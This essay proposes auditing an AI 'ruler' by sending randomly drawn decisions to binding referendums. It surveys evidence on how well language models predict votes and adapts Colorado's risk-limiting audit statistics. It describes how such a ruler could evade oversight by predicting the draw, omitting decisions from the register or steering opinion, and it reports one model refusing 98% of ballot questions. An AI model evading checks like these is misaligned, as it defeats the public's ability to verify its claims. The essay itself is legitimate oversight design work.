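# Randomly chosen referendums as a test of an AI ruler's predictions of public consent

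## How the audit would work

An AI ruler is an AI system with authority to make public decisions, which it justifies by predicting that people would agree to them. No government works this way today, but *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a survey in which 25% of respondents favoured letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about running their country. One possible check on such a ruler is an audit by referendum. Auditors pick a small random sample of the ruler's decisions, voters settle them in binding referendums, and the auditors compare the results with predictions that the ruler had to submit beforehand.

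### A ruler that vouches for itself

The ruler acts on the grounds that a majority would vote for its decision, but the only evidence for this is the ruler's own forecast. No vote is held, so nobody finds out if the forecast is wrong.

Isaac Asimov imagined an early version of this in his 1955 short story "Franchise". The computer Multivac questions one American, Norman Muller, and uses his answers and its other data to work out how the 2008 presidential election would have gone. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, discuss the story alongside two earlier real forecasts, the pollster George Gallup's prediction of Roosevelt's win in 1936 and the UNIVAC I computer's prediction of Eisenhower's landslide in 1952. Anyone could check those two forecasts against a full count of real votes, but Multivac's can't be checked this way because nobody votes.

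Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that citizens could not catch a bad ruler by reading its reasons if it were far more capable than they are. Better tools may reveal hidden reasoning, but some of it may consist of steps that no human mind can follow. Rost sees a more limited option in the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, on which people need not understand an authority's reasoning so long as they can judge its track record. But the track record is also hard to judge. The ruler changes the world it governs, so people cannot easily tell how things would have gone without it, and it can foresee and shape the measures by which they judge it.

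The audit avoids the first of these difficulties by checking only the ruler's claim that a majority would vote for a decision, which is a much narrower question than whether the ruler governs well. Holding the vote tests that claim without a model of the economy or a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The other difficulty remains, since a ruler that can shape public opinion may be able to make its own predictions come true.

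### Predicted consent and consent

Predicted consent is the ruler's claim that a majority would vote for a given decision if asked. The claim can be true even though nobody has agreed to anything. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, gives the example of an office assistant who arranges a meeting or orders new furniture without being asked. The employer would have made the same request later, but may still fairly feel wronged. A referendum can show whether the prediction was right, but it can't settle the philosophical dispute over whether a good enough prediction could ever stand in for consent.

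The phrase "if asked" leaves open who asks, when, in what words, and after how much debate. Revel and Pénigaud hold that the collective will does not exist independently of the procedure that brings it out, and that people's preferences depend on the setting in which they decide. If they are right, the claim that "the people would agree" is too vague to be proved wrong, so the ruler has to predict the result of a particular vote on a particular question.

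Revel and Pénigaud also warn against basing any binding decision on an AI's reading of the public will. The audit addresses this concern only for the decisions that go to a vote, since the AI's reading is still binding for all the others.

### The seven steps

If an AI ruler made 10,000 decisions a year, or about 27 a day, no electorate could vote on all of them. The audit would put only a sample to a vote, for example one in a hundred.

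1. The ruler enters every decision in the decision register, the complete list from which the auditors will draw, along with the exact question that voters would face. This has to come first, since nobody can draw a decision that is not on the list, and a ruler could protect its worst decisions by leaving them off.
2. The ruler makes a sealed prediction for each entry, which it cannot afterwards change and which voters cannot see. It does this before anyone knows which entries will go to a vote, so it has no way to save its careful work for the ones that count.
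3. The auditors hold the draw, a random selection of entries from the register. The entries they select are the held-out decisions. The draw comes before any decision on the list takes effect, because a vote on something already done is a different vote.
4. Voters settle each held-out decision in a binding referendum, while the other decisions go ahead on the strength of the ruler's prediction. The vote takes place with the predictions still under seal.
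5. The auditors open the predictions once the count is final. Any earlier, and the forecast could sway the result.
6. The auditors compare predictions with results. A miss is a held-out decision for which the ruler predicted consent and the voters refused it. From the misses in the sample the auditors estimate the miss rate, the share of all registered decisions that would be misses if every one went to a vote.
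7. The authorities apply a consequence that they wrote down before the first draw, such as a larger sample next time or the loss of the ruler's power over some class of decisions. After the results are in, everyone with a stake in them will have a view about how strict the rule ought to be.

Decisions arrive all year, so the cycle would repeat in batches. A weekly batch would hold about 192 decisions, and the draw would send about two of them to a vote. Some decisions cannot wait for a campaign. Voters could confirm or undo those afterwards, but they would then know something about how the decisions had turned out, and the ruler would have to predict the result of that later vote.

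The forecast is sealed because people who believe a forecast can make it come true. In a 2019 forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai likewise says that the output of AI predictors in general must be kept isolated until it is time to score it, though people may freely look at the question. A reader's comment under the post gives the usual example, in which a predictor that everyone trusts forecasts that a company's shares will fall by the end of the day, and they fall because everyone trusts it.

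Voters know that the ruler registers only decisions for which it predicts a majority, so they can guess that the sealed envelope contains a yes, but they can't see the predicted margin or the ruler's confidence. The audit also catches only wrong predictions of consent. If the ruler wrongly predicts a refusal, it drops the proposal, which never reaches the register. Making the ruler register its dropped proposals too would ease both problems, but it would lengthen the list and lead to some votes on proposals the ruler expects voters to reject.

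A miss doesn't by itself show that the ruler predicts badly. Suppose it gives each of its 10,000 decisions a 95% chance of winning a majority, and those estimates are accurate. If all of them went to a vote, it should expect 500 misses. *Meta Jury Markets*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson on how to choose between ways of reaching a verdict, lists this property, calibration, as one measure of quality: events given a 10% chance should happen 10% of the time. But calibration is not enough for a ruler, because one that acted whenever it saw a 51% chance of a majority could be perfectly calibrated and still go against the voters nearly half the time. So the rule in step 7 has to set a miss rate that people will accept, which is a political choice rather than a statistical one.

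### Why the sample has to be random

In statistics a holdout is a part of the data that the analyst keeps away from a model while building it, and then uses to test it. The precaution is necessary because a model can fit the cases it has seen very closely and do badly on new ones, a fault known as overfitting. The blog post *AI endorses ballot measures* (2024) describes a homely case. Its writer built a model to recommend votes on ballot measures, held out all the measures of 2024, and looked at what the model predicted for them. There was little data to learn from, and the writer was not surprised that the model overfitted. (Subtle changes to the text describing a measure also changed the model's recommendation, which is a good argument for fixing the question in step 1.)

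The audit borrows the idea of a holdout, in which an analyst keeps back known answers to test predictions against. In the audit, the answer doesn't exist until people vote, so every test requires a referendum.

Random selection makes it possible to estimate the miss rate for all 10,000 decisions in the register from only 100 votes. Each decision has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of selection, whether or not it would be a miss, so on average the sample contains the same proportion of misses as the register. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 decisions, or 5%, would be misses. A random draw of 100 will contain about five of them, give or take a few by chance. If the ruler instead picks 100 from the same register and can tell which decisions are safe, the votes will show no misses. If protesters pick them and are good at spotting unpopular decisions, the votes might show 100 misses out of 100.

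Every decision must have an equal chance of being drawn, and the ruler must also be unable to predict the draw. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), explains why in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. He considers a learning system whose human overseers grade a few of its choices, selected at random after it has made them. If the system cannot predict the selection, it cannot treat the graded cases differently from the rest, so if it behaves well on the graded cases, it must also behave well on the others. A ruler that could predict the draw could make honest forecasts for the 100 decisions going to referendum and do as it liked with the other 9,900.

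Multivac would also fail here. According to the newsletter Strength In Numbers, the voter in "Franchise" is the citizen Multivac itself calculates to be the most representative, though Slater calls the choice a lottery. Multivac's evidence about the public can therefore be no more accurate than the picture of the public it already had.

A sample can be biased even if nobody rigs it. A reader commenting on Hanson's essay on juries imagines a forecaster who predicts that juries will convict every defendant. Ninety-nine defendants in a hundred believe the forecast and take a plea bargain. The remaining one is guilty but wants the publicity of a trial. Juries convict every defendant who goes to trial, so the forecast looks perfect, but nobody has learned what a jury would have done with the other 99. The commenter proposes refusing plea bargains in a random sample of cases, just as the audit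 would choose referendums at random.

Citizens could still force votes by petition on decisions they hate, and these votes could block individual bad decisions. But their results cannot go into the estimate of the miss rate.

### Where the pieces come from

Nobody appears to have proposed the whole procedure, and nobody has tried it. Christiano came closest on the AI side. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, he describes a system that does what it predicts a human would have told it to do and consults the human only when a biased coin comes up heads. He adds that a group, even a whole electorate, could play the human's part, which he calls "democracy-in-the-loop" and says has "a few practical issues". His sample coin comes up heads 0.001% of the time, which for a ruler making 10,000 decisions a year would mean one vote a decade. But he wants the consultations mainly to supply the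 predictor with training data and keep the overseers in practice, and he sets no pass mark or penalty for a poor record.

In *Michael Abramowicz, Guest-Blogging*, the law professor Abramowicz (2008) describes a similar design without AI, in which traders bet on what a randomly chosen member of a group would decide after hearing detailed arguments. The market's forecast becomes the group's decision. A tenth of the decisions are then randomly selected for such a person to judge, and the verdict settles the bets. Traders get their money back on the rest. The verdict never changes the group's decision, which Abramowicz considers a strength because one foolish judge can then do no harm. Votes in the audit are binding, so a foolish vote stands. But this gives voters a reason to take the question seriously, and the held-out decisions at least have people's actual agreement or refusal behind them.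 Unlike a trader, an AI ruler loses no money on a bad forecast, so step 7 has to take the place of the bets.

In *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, Hanson objects that under Abramowicz's design, traders who predict the verdicts of elected legislators will reproduce whatever illusions the legislators are pandering to. The same objection applies to the audit, because a ruler that correctly predicted every popular mistake, and acted on each of them, would make no wrong predictions. Hanson prefers futarchy, in which voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests that such a government reject at random about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt, to keep the market's estimates unbiased. He reasons that withholding a change at random does much less harm than imposing one at random. A binding vote on a held-out decision limits harm in the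 same way, since it can at most delay or stop something the ruler was about to do.

Several parts of the audit are already in common use. Election officials check machine counts against randomly drawn paper ballots, and tax authorities audit randomly chosen taxpayers. Combining forecasts with a few real verdicts is newer and has so far been done on a very small scale. Kleros, a company that runs online juries, reports in *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* on sixteen real-money markets on one man's opinion of films. It settled five of them against his actual ratings.

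## How well AI has predicted real votes

Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals up to four times a year, which makes Switzerland a good place to check whether an AI can predict what a majority will accept. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine language models the official texts for 48 federal votes between March 2021 and March 2026, told them to answer yes or no, and compared their answers with the results.

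### Forty-eight Swiss referendums

Each model received every proposal in the four national languages and at three lengths, from a summary paragraph to the full booklet with the arguments on both sides. The main figures come from the German summaries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of those, so the figures cover the other eight models.

Barmettler asked the models how they would vote themselves, not how the Swiss would vote, to measure the models' political leanings. A model can vote against a proposal and still predict that it will pass, so asking for forecasts might have produced answers closer to the actual results.

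In the table below, a vote is close if the winning side got 55% or less (13 votes) and decisive if it got more than 60% (27 votes). Barmettler does not include the last two columns, but they can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Matches with the result, all votes | Close votes | Decisive votes | Times the model answered yes | Times voters then said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
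| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 92.3% | 100% | 23 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 92.3% | 96.3% | 24 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85.1% | 69.2% | 96.2% | 21 | 3 |
| Command A | 79.2% | 53.8% | 88.9% | 24 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.9% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 31 | 11 |
| Mistral Large | 70.8% | 53.8% | 85.2% | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 38.5% | 88.0% | 25 | 9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.4% | 53.8% | 74.1% | 3 | 0 |

Six of the eight models agreed with the voters at least 85% of the time on decisive votes. On close votes, the bottom five models were right a combined 34 times out of 65, about the same as random guessing.

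These percentages should be compared with what simple rules would score. Voters rejected 26 of the 48 proposals, so always answering no would have scored 54%. A more sensible rule is to follow the government's recommendation. Barmettler gives no score for that rule, but the other figures put limits on it. DeepSeek answered 46 of the questions, matching the government's advice on 41 and the voters' decision on 32. Since it differed from the government on only five votes, the government must have been on the winning side in between 27 and 37 of the 46, or 59% to 80%. Only GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen clearly beat that range. The other five models may have done no better than someone who always followed the government's advice.

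The last column counts misses as the audit would if the model were the ruler. Grok matched the voters least often but has no misses, because it answered yes only three times and voters accepted all three proposals. It would have turned down 19 of the 22 proposals that voters wanted, and Mistral would have turned down 14. A ruler that predicted consent this rarely would easily pass the audit, since only decisions for which it predicts consent enter the decision register. Llama and DeepSeek answered yes more often, and voters rejected more than a third of the proposals they said yes to.

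GPT-5.4 made only one error in 48 votes, but its true error rate could be much higher. If the 48 votes were a random sample from a much longer list, the exact two-sided 95% interval for that rate would run from 0.05% to about 11%. Only the 23 yes answers are relevant to the audit, and one error in 23 is compatible with an error rate of up to 22%. At that rate, a ruler making 10,000 decisions a year would make 2,200 against the voters' wishes.

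### Memory or foresight

Many of the 48 votes took place before the models came out, and the training data probably included news reports of the results, so the models may have recalled those results instead of predicting them. Barmettler calls this the most serious problem for the comparison with voters, and checks for it by separating the votes before each model's release from the votes after it. Command A matched 80% of the earlier results and six of the eight later ones (75%). Llama matched 75% of the earlier results and five of the eight later ones (62.5%). Neither drop is statistically significant, but eight votes are too few to measure accuracy precisely. Six out of eight is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between 35% and 97%. Barmettler gives no such comparison for GPT-5.4.

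There are other reasons to suspect that the two best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude, memorized the results. Barmettler argues that a model that had memorized them should give the same answer in every language. Mistral did so across all four languages on only 50% of votes and Llama on 58%, which Barmettler counts as evidence against memorization. By the same reasoning, the consistency of GPT-5.4 (98%) and Claude (94%) suggests memorization. Each also got 12 of 13 close votes right, though a summary paragraph gives little hint of which way a 51–49 vote will go. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about once in 600 attempts. A more capable model would also be more consistent and more accurate, so this isn't proof, but it is reason enough not to read the 97.9% as a forecasting record.

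Nobody else seems to have tested recent models on a long series of real ballot measures. The evidence from forecasts that were certainly made before the result comes from elections.

### Elections that had not happened yet

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races. Verasight sells surveys, so it has a commercial interest in real surveys doing better, though the study's design looks fair. It invented 1,000 voters for each state, matched to the state's population, and had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate how each would vote. It froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date. The simulation's error in predicting the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the polls (both are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives extra weight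 to large misses). The simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners, compared with 10 for the polls.

An error of 8.3 points in the margin is an error of about 4 points in each side's share. Suppose a ruler's forecasts of yes votes had errors of that size, following a bell curve around the true share. When it forecast 52% in favour, it would be wrong to expect a majority about three times in ten. When it forecast 60%, it would be wrong less than once in a hundred. How often it was wrong would therefore depend heavily on how many close decisions it chose to take.

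Verasight's simulation ran 5.7 points too Republican on average, which accounts for much of its error. A ruler could correct a consistent bias after seeing a few results, but it is unclear whether this bias is consistent. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) simulated voters for that year's House elections, giving them biographies, memories of political events and, in some cases, news to read. Democrats led by 18.7 points in this simulation, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Although this comparison is with polls rather than the vote count, the simulation seems to lean in the opposite direction from Verasight's.

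The choice of model can matter even more than the method. The University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026) describes a simulation of a British parliamentary by-election. James Ransom and Richard Whittle created 42,265 imaginary voters from census data and had six models vote for them, choosing from all fourteen candidates. Two of the models handled only a 1% sample. Four of the six models predicted a Reform UK win, but Labour's Andy Burnham won with 54.8% to Reform's 34.5%. All six overestimated Reform's share, with predictions ranging from 38.5% to 80.5%. GPT-5.4-mini came closest, with 60.7% for Burnham, but Whittle points out that you can't tell which model is right until the votes are counted.

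The test was hard because most of the six models were small, cheap and run at minimal effort, and they were given only a one-line description of each voter. They reproduced the usual differences between old and young and between men and women, but mostly missed Burnham's personal popularity and the tactical voting against Reform. A ruler would have similar trouble forecasting a referendum whenever the result depended on the campaign.

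The Pew Research Center, which does not sell surveys, reached a similar conclusion when it tested AI on opinion polls. It used digital twins, simulations of particular real people built from what is known about them. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. In Verasight's Senate simulation, by contrast, the differences between groups were too small.

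In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model the profiles of real survey respondents from three past presidential elections. The models guessed about 85% of the individual votes correctly, but for some groups the predicted vote share was off by 10 points or more. The wrong guesses did not cancel out in the total because they favoured one party more than the other. Asking the model several times and taking its most common answer did not help, because it made the same mistake each time.

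*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans with their "digital twins", AI simulations based on each person's answers to 500 questions, across 19 new studies. Twins given all 500 answers estimated the population's average response no better than simulated people given only demographic details. The researchers estimated that using the twins to predict an average was about as accurate as asking ten real people. The twins did worse on politics than on social questions or personality.

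An AI ruler would not need to simulate individual voters. It could read polls, commission its own, and forecast the total directly, so it would be unfair to judge it by these simulations alone. Researchers at the survey platform Prolific compared the two approaches on a survey of 996 Americans. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating individuals from demographic details produced three times the error of asking the model for the overall result. Prolific has an interest in promoting real respondents, but this comparison is between two uses of AI. Simulated electorates may therefore understate what a model can do. Nobody in these studies asked a current model for a direct forecast of a referendum that had not yet taken place, which is what an AI ruler would have to produce.

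Better models will not necessarily close the gap by themselves. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that in an earlier round of the company's tests, after it switched to GPT-5 and added real turnout records and more information about voters' attitudes, its forecast of the midterm vote improved but its estimate of Donald Trump's approval rating got worse. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models on Americans' policy opinions and found large differences between them and severe sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

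### Stretching a small sample of citizens

AI forecasts look more useful as a supplement to real answers. César Hidalgo's research group works on what it calls augmented democracy, in which software agents learn a citizen's preferences and express them on individual policies, so people need not choose between whole party programmes. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used data from 267 Brazilian volunteers in an online experiment during the 2022 presidential election. The volunteers made 8,719 choices between random pairs of policies, drawn from a list of 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro.

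The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with details such as age, education and political orientation, then had the models predict the choices of the other half. The best model got 77% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than assuming that everyone prefers the proposals of the candidate on their own side. They could also predict choices between two policies of the same candidate, where that assumption can't be used.

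They then tried to recover the opinions of all 267 volunteers from a few of them:

1. They took a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, and calculated how often each policy won when it appeared in a pair.
2. They compared these scores with the scores from all 267. The sample accounted for about 30% of the variation between policies (a statistic called R²).
3. They trained a model on the same 13 people and had it predict the choices of another fifth of the volunteers from their personal details.
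4. They added the predicted choices to the real ones and calculated the scores again. R² rose to about 75%.

When the starting sample was 25% of the volunteers, the gain was only 7 to 10 points. That makes sense, because the model mostly supplies general knowledge about what sort of person likes what sort of policy, and a larger sample already contains much of that. The 267 participants were volunteers, not a cross-section of Brazil, and a choice between two policies is easier to imagine than a yes-or-no vote on one of them with its costs stated.

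An AI ruler could use the same method to learn more from small surveys before it predicts a vote. But the auditors could not use it to hold fewer referendums by treating the ruler's predicted votes as extra real ones, since they would then be checking the ruler's predictions against its own predictions.

### How accurate a forecast could be

Even a perfect model of a person would sometimes be wrong, because people do not always give the same answer twice. When people in the panel that Peng and colleagues used answered the same questions again, they scored 82% for agreement with their earlier answers, where 100% is perfect agreement. The twins scored 75% on this scale and random answers 63%. This inconsistency limits predictions of a majority less than predictions of individuals, because many random changes of mind cancel out in a large electorate.

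A bigger obstacle is that what people tell a survey differs from how they vote. *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?* (Funk, 2013) compared the results of 184 Swiss federal votes with telephone surveys in which people said, two or three weeks later, how they had voted. Although the surveys asked about votes already cast, they were off by 4.7 points on average and by nearly 20 at most. In one case, 72% of the voters surveyed said they had supported better conditions for working mothers, when 55% of voters had actually done so. Some of the average error is chance, since each survey covered only about 1,000 people, but for roughly half the votes the gap was too large for chance to explain easily.

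The gap also varied by subject. People overstated their support for gender equality and international integration and understated their support for limits on immigration, but Funk found no significant difference on health or the retirement age. A ruler that had learned about public opinion from surveys could therefore forecast pension votes well and immigration votes badly. Models' accuracy also varies by subject. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave models some of a Taiwanese respondent's survey answers and had them predict others. Their accuracy averaged 52%, but ranged from 67% on attitudes to the parties to 23% on sovereignty, perhaps the most important question in Taiwanese politics. A low overall miss rate could hide a very high one on the subjects people care about most.

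A referendum records what voters wanted on one day, and they may want something else later. Danish voters rejected the European Union's Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and accepted it in 1993. Irish voters rejected the Nice Treaty in 2001 and accepted it in 2002, then did the same with the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and 2009. The second votes were on different terms, because Denmark had obtained exemptions from parts of the treaty and Ireland had obtained assurances on matters such as its military neutrality. Still, an accurate forecast of the first vote would have been a bad guide to the second. If voters refuse a decision and the ruler tries again with better terms, the new version therefore needs its own entry in the register and its own prediction, and the first refusal still counts as a miss.

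## Colorado's election audits and the rule for when to stop

Since November 2017, Colorado officials have followed each statewide election with a risk-limiting audit, which is probably the closest procedure in regular use to the audit of an AI ruler. The state's voting machines produce a separate reading of every ballot, and officials check a random sample of those readings against the paper ballots. They keep checking until they have strong evidence that the announced winner actually won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand.

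### The audit of November 2025

*Rule 25. Post-election audit* (Colorado Secretary of State, 2024) requires the Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, to publish the risk limit at least 32 days before election day, so nobody can loosen the standard after seeing the results. The office set a 3% limit for the election of 4 November 2025, which covered local contests and statewide ballot measures (Colorado Secretary of State, *Risk-limit Set for the 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025).

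On 7 November officials picked the contests to audit. They chose Proposition MM, a ballot measure, as the statewide contest, and at least one other contest for each county that used voting machines.

The counties finished counting on 14 November, and by then each had to have two files ready. The cast vote record holds the machine's reading of each ballot card (a long ballot can run to several cards). The ballot manifest lists each batch of cards, how many cards it contains and which sealed container holds it. The county has to keep the manifest independently of the voting system and check that both files show the same number of cards. It then computes a hash of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the contents, and uploads the files and hashes to the state.

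Three days later, at a public meeting on 17 November, people rolled a ten-sided die twenty times and got 54023377576816319259, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). A program used that number as its seed, or starting point, to pick cards from the manifests. Anyone with the seed and the manifests can rerun the program and get the same list. Nobody could have worked out the list before the last roll, and by then the counties could no longer change their files unnoticed.

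In each county, a board of voters nominated by the two major parties then examined the selected cards and typed in the votes they saw, and software compared their entries with the machine's. Denver's board examined 213 of 385,029 cards and found no discrepancies in the contests under audit and one in another contest, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Denver County Audit Report* (2025). Larimer County's board examined 208 of 191,186 cards and found none in any contest (Colorado Secretary of State, *Larimer County Audit Report*, 2025). Both needed only one round. Colorado's counties finished on 19 November, two days after the dice roll, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025).

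The size of the sample depends on how close the contest was, and very little on the size of the county. Montrose County had 16,790 cards, less than a twentieth of Denver's total, but its board still examined 187 of them, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Montrose County Audit Report* (2025). The closest contests listed for Denver and Montrose both had margins of just under 4%.

A discrepancy can force the board to examine more cards only if it shrinks the winner's lead. According to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) FAQs*, the most common cause of discrepancies is a board fetching the wrong card. The office's *2025 Coordinated Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* also lists typing mistakes, unclear marks, and cases where the machine counted a choice that the voter had tried to correct. The office classes these last cases as a "limitation"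 of the system, and maintains that no discrepancy has ever come from a machine failing to work as intended. Since the office also oversees the machines, it has some interest in classifying the cases that way. But it looks for causes only after the audit is over, so its explanations cannot end the audit early. The auditors of an AI ruler should likewise count every wrong prediction before anyone explains it.

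Audits sometimes continue past the first round. The Colorado Secretary of State's *2024 General Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* refers to a data file from "Round 3", so that audit apparently needed at least three rounds. When The Durango Herald reported on the system, no audit had ever ended in a full recount, according to the Secretary of State's office.

### What the risk limit means

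The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. With a limit of 3%, if the machines have named the wrong winner, there is at least a 97% chance that the audit will lead to a full hand count that corrects the result. The limit does not measure how common wrong results are.

The 3% limit is the largest chance that a wrong result will pass the audit. The chance that a passed result is wrong also depends on how many results were wrong to begin with. Suppose the machines name the wrong winner in one contest out of 1,000, and officials audit 100,000 contests. About 100 results are wrong, and at most about three of those pass. All 99,900 correct results also pass, some of them after a full count, so less than one in 30,000 passed results is wrong. If a hacker had instead reversed every result, the audits would still pass at most 3% of them, and all of those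 would be wrong.

According to the Colorado Secretary of State, an audit allows officials to say there is "a high probability" that the reported winners are correct. That is true only if wrong results were fairly rare to begin with. Likewise, if an AI ruler passed an audit with a 3% risk limit, it would be a mistake to announce a 97% chance that it predicted consent well. How confident people should be also depends on how much reason they had to trust the ruler before the audit.

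### Why repeated looks need their own test

If auditors can extend an audit, they have several chances to stop. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) warn in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* that this repeated testing creates extra opportunities to approve a wrong result by luck. For example, a standard two-sided test with a 5% error rate gives a false positive about 14% of the time when it is applied five times at equal intervals as the data come in. If the number of tests is unlimited, a false positive is certain eventually.

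A sequential test avoids this by using a stopping threshold that stays valid however often the auditors check the results. Ottoboni and colleagues use a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. To see how its simplest form works, suppose the machines report that yes beat no by 52.5% to 47.5%, a margin of 5 percentage points. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. A yes ballot is 1.05 times as likely under the reported result as under a tie (52.5 divided by 50), so they multiply the score by 1.05. For a no ballot, they multiply it by 0.95. With a risk limit of 5%, they stop and confirm the result when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%.

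If the vote was really a tie, the score goes up 5% half the time and down 5% half the time, like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. Someone who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching 20 dollars. If the chance were higher, the bets would be profitable on average and therefore not fair. The auditors can therefore check the score after every ballot and still have at most a 5% chance of confirming a "yes" win when the vote was a tie. If "no" won, the chance of a wrong confirmation is even lower.

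If the reported result is correct, the score tends to grow, but slowly. Each ballot adds about m²/2 to its logarithm on average, where m is the margin, and the audit can stop once the logarithm reaches ln(1/α), where α is the risk limit. The auditors should therefore expect to need about 2·ln(1/α)/m² ballots, or about 2,400 for a 5% margin and a 5% risk limit.

Results from referendums on an AI ruler's decisions would also arrive a few at a time, with everyone watching the tally, so the auditors would need the same kind of test. Suppose the public will not tolerate a miss rate of 10% and the ruler is supposed to achieve 5%. Each time voters accept a held-out decision, the auditors multiply the score by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. Each miss halves the score, which then takes about 13 acceptances to recover. At a score of 20, the auditors can conclude, with a risk limit of 5%, that the miss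 rate is below 10%.

People would probably also want a running estimate of the miss rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only if the auditors fixed the sample size beforehand. They can instead use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each new result, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. To build it, the auditors run a sequential test of each possible miss rate and keep the rates not yet ruled out. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one from the same sample, because the 95% guarantee has to hold no matter when the auditors look.

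### Polling the ballots or checking the machine

The test that needs 2,400 ballots is used in a ballot-polling audit, in which auditors read a random sample of the paper ballots and ignore what the machine recorded for each one. Polling needs very little equipment, and it needs few ballots when the result is lopsided. Ottoboni and colleagues estimate that, if the reported margins were right, polling about 1% of ballots would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the 2016 presidential result in 42 states at a risk limit of 5%.

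Colorado's counties use comparison audits, which check each selected card against the machine's reading of that same card. Denver's Referred Question 2G shows how few cards this can require. Yes won by 14,114 votes, which the Colorado Secretary of State gives as 3.67% of all the cards in the county. A misread card can shift the margin by at most two votes, by turning a no into a yes, so a false win for yes would require at least 7,057 misread cards, or 1.83% of the total. With that many errors, a randomly chosen card would match its machine reading at most 98.17% of the time, and 213 randomly chosen cards would all match at most about 2% of the time. That is below the 3% limit, so the audit can stop if all 213 match.

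The same reasoning gives a general formula. With no discrepancies, a comparison audit needs about 2·ln(1/α)/m cards. The only difference from the polling formula is that the margin is not squared, but for close contests the effect is enormous. These are the approximate numbers for a risk limit of 5%, if every card contains a valid vote:

| Margin | Ballot-polling audit | Comparison audit |
|---|---|---|
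| 20% | 150 | 30 |
| 10% | 600 | 60 |
| 5% | 2,400 | 120 |
| 2% | 15,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 600 |

In practice, officials plan for slightly more cards so that one stray error does not force another round. For an earlier primary, the Colorado Secretary of State estimated samples of 195 cards for a margin of 3.74% and 95 for 7.68%, both at a 3% risk limit. Halving the margin roughly doubled the sample, as the formula predicts. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) cites about 1,200 ballots for a comparison audit at a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit. This is twice the number in the table, probably because the calculator they used allows for some errors.

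Polling takes many more ballots because each vote for the losing side lowers the score, even when the count is perfect. In the example with a 5% margin, 47.5% of the ballots are for no. In a comparison audit, a no ballot that the machine recorded as no is a match and is as good evidence as a correctly recorded yes ballot, so only the machine's mistakes lower the score.

Auditors can make comparisons like this only if the machine has committed to an answer for each ballot, and an AI ruler would likewise have to commit to a prediction for each proposal. For example, a register might hold 10,000 proposals, including those the ruler means to drop, and the ruler might predict that voters would accept 5,250 and refuse 4,750. If it disclosed only those totals, auditors would need roughly 2,400 referendums to confirm that voters would accept more than half. About 120 referendums without a mistake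 would be enough if the ruler had sealed a prediction for each proposal, because the claim that voters would accept more than half could then be false only if at least 250 predictions were wrong.

Separate predictions also prevent errors from cancelling out. A ruler could get the total exactly right while being wrong about thousands of individual proposals, as long as it made equally many mistakes in each direction.

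But the saving depends on mistakes being rare. Voting machines hardly ever misread a ballot, whereas even a good ruler might wrongly predict public consent for 5% of its decisions. The closer its true error rate is to the highest rate people will accept, the more referendums it takes to tell the two apart.

### From ballots to referendums

Most parts of Colorado's procedure have a counterpart in the audit of an AI ruler:

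| Colorado | AI ruler |
|---|---|
| Cast vote record, with a reading of each card | Sealed prediction for each decision |
| Ballot manifest | Decision register |
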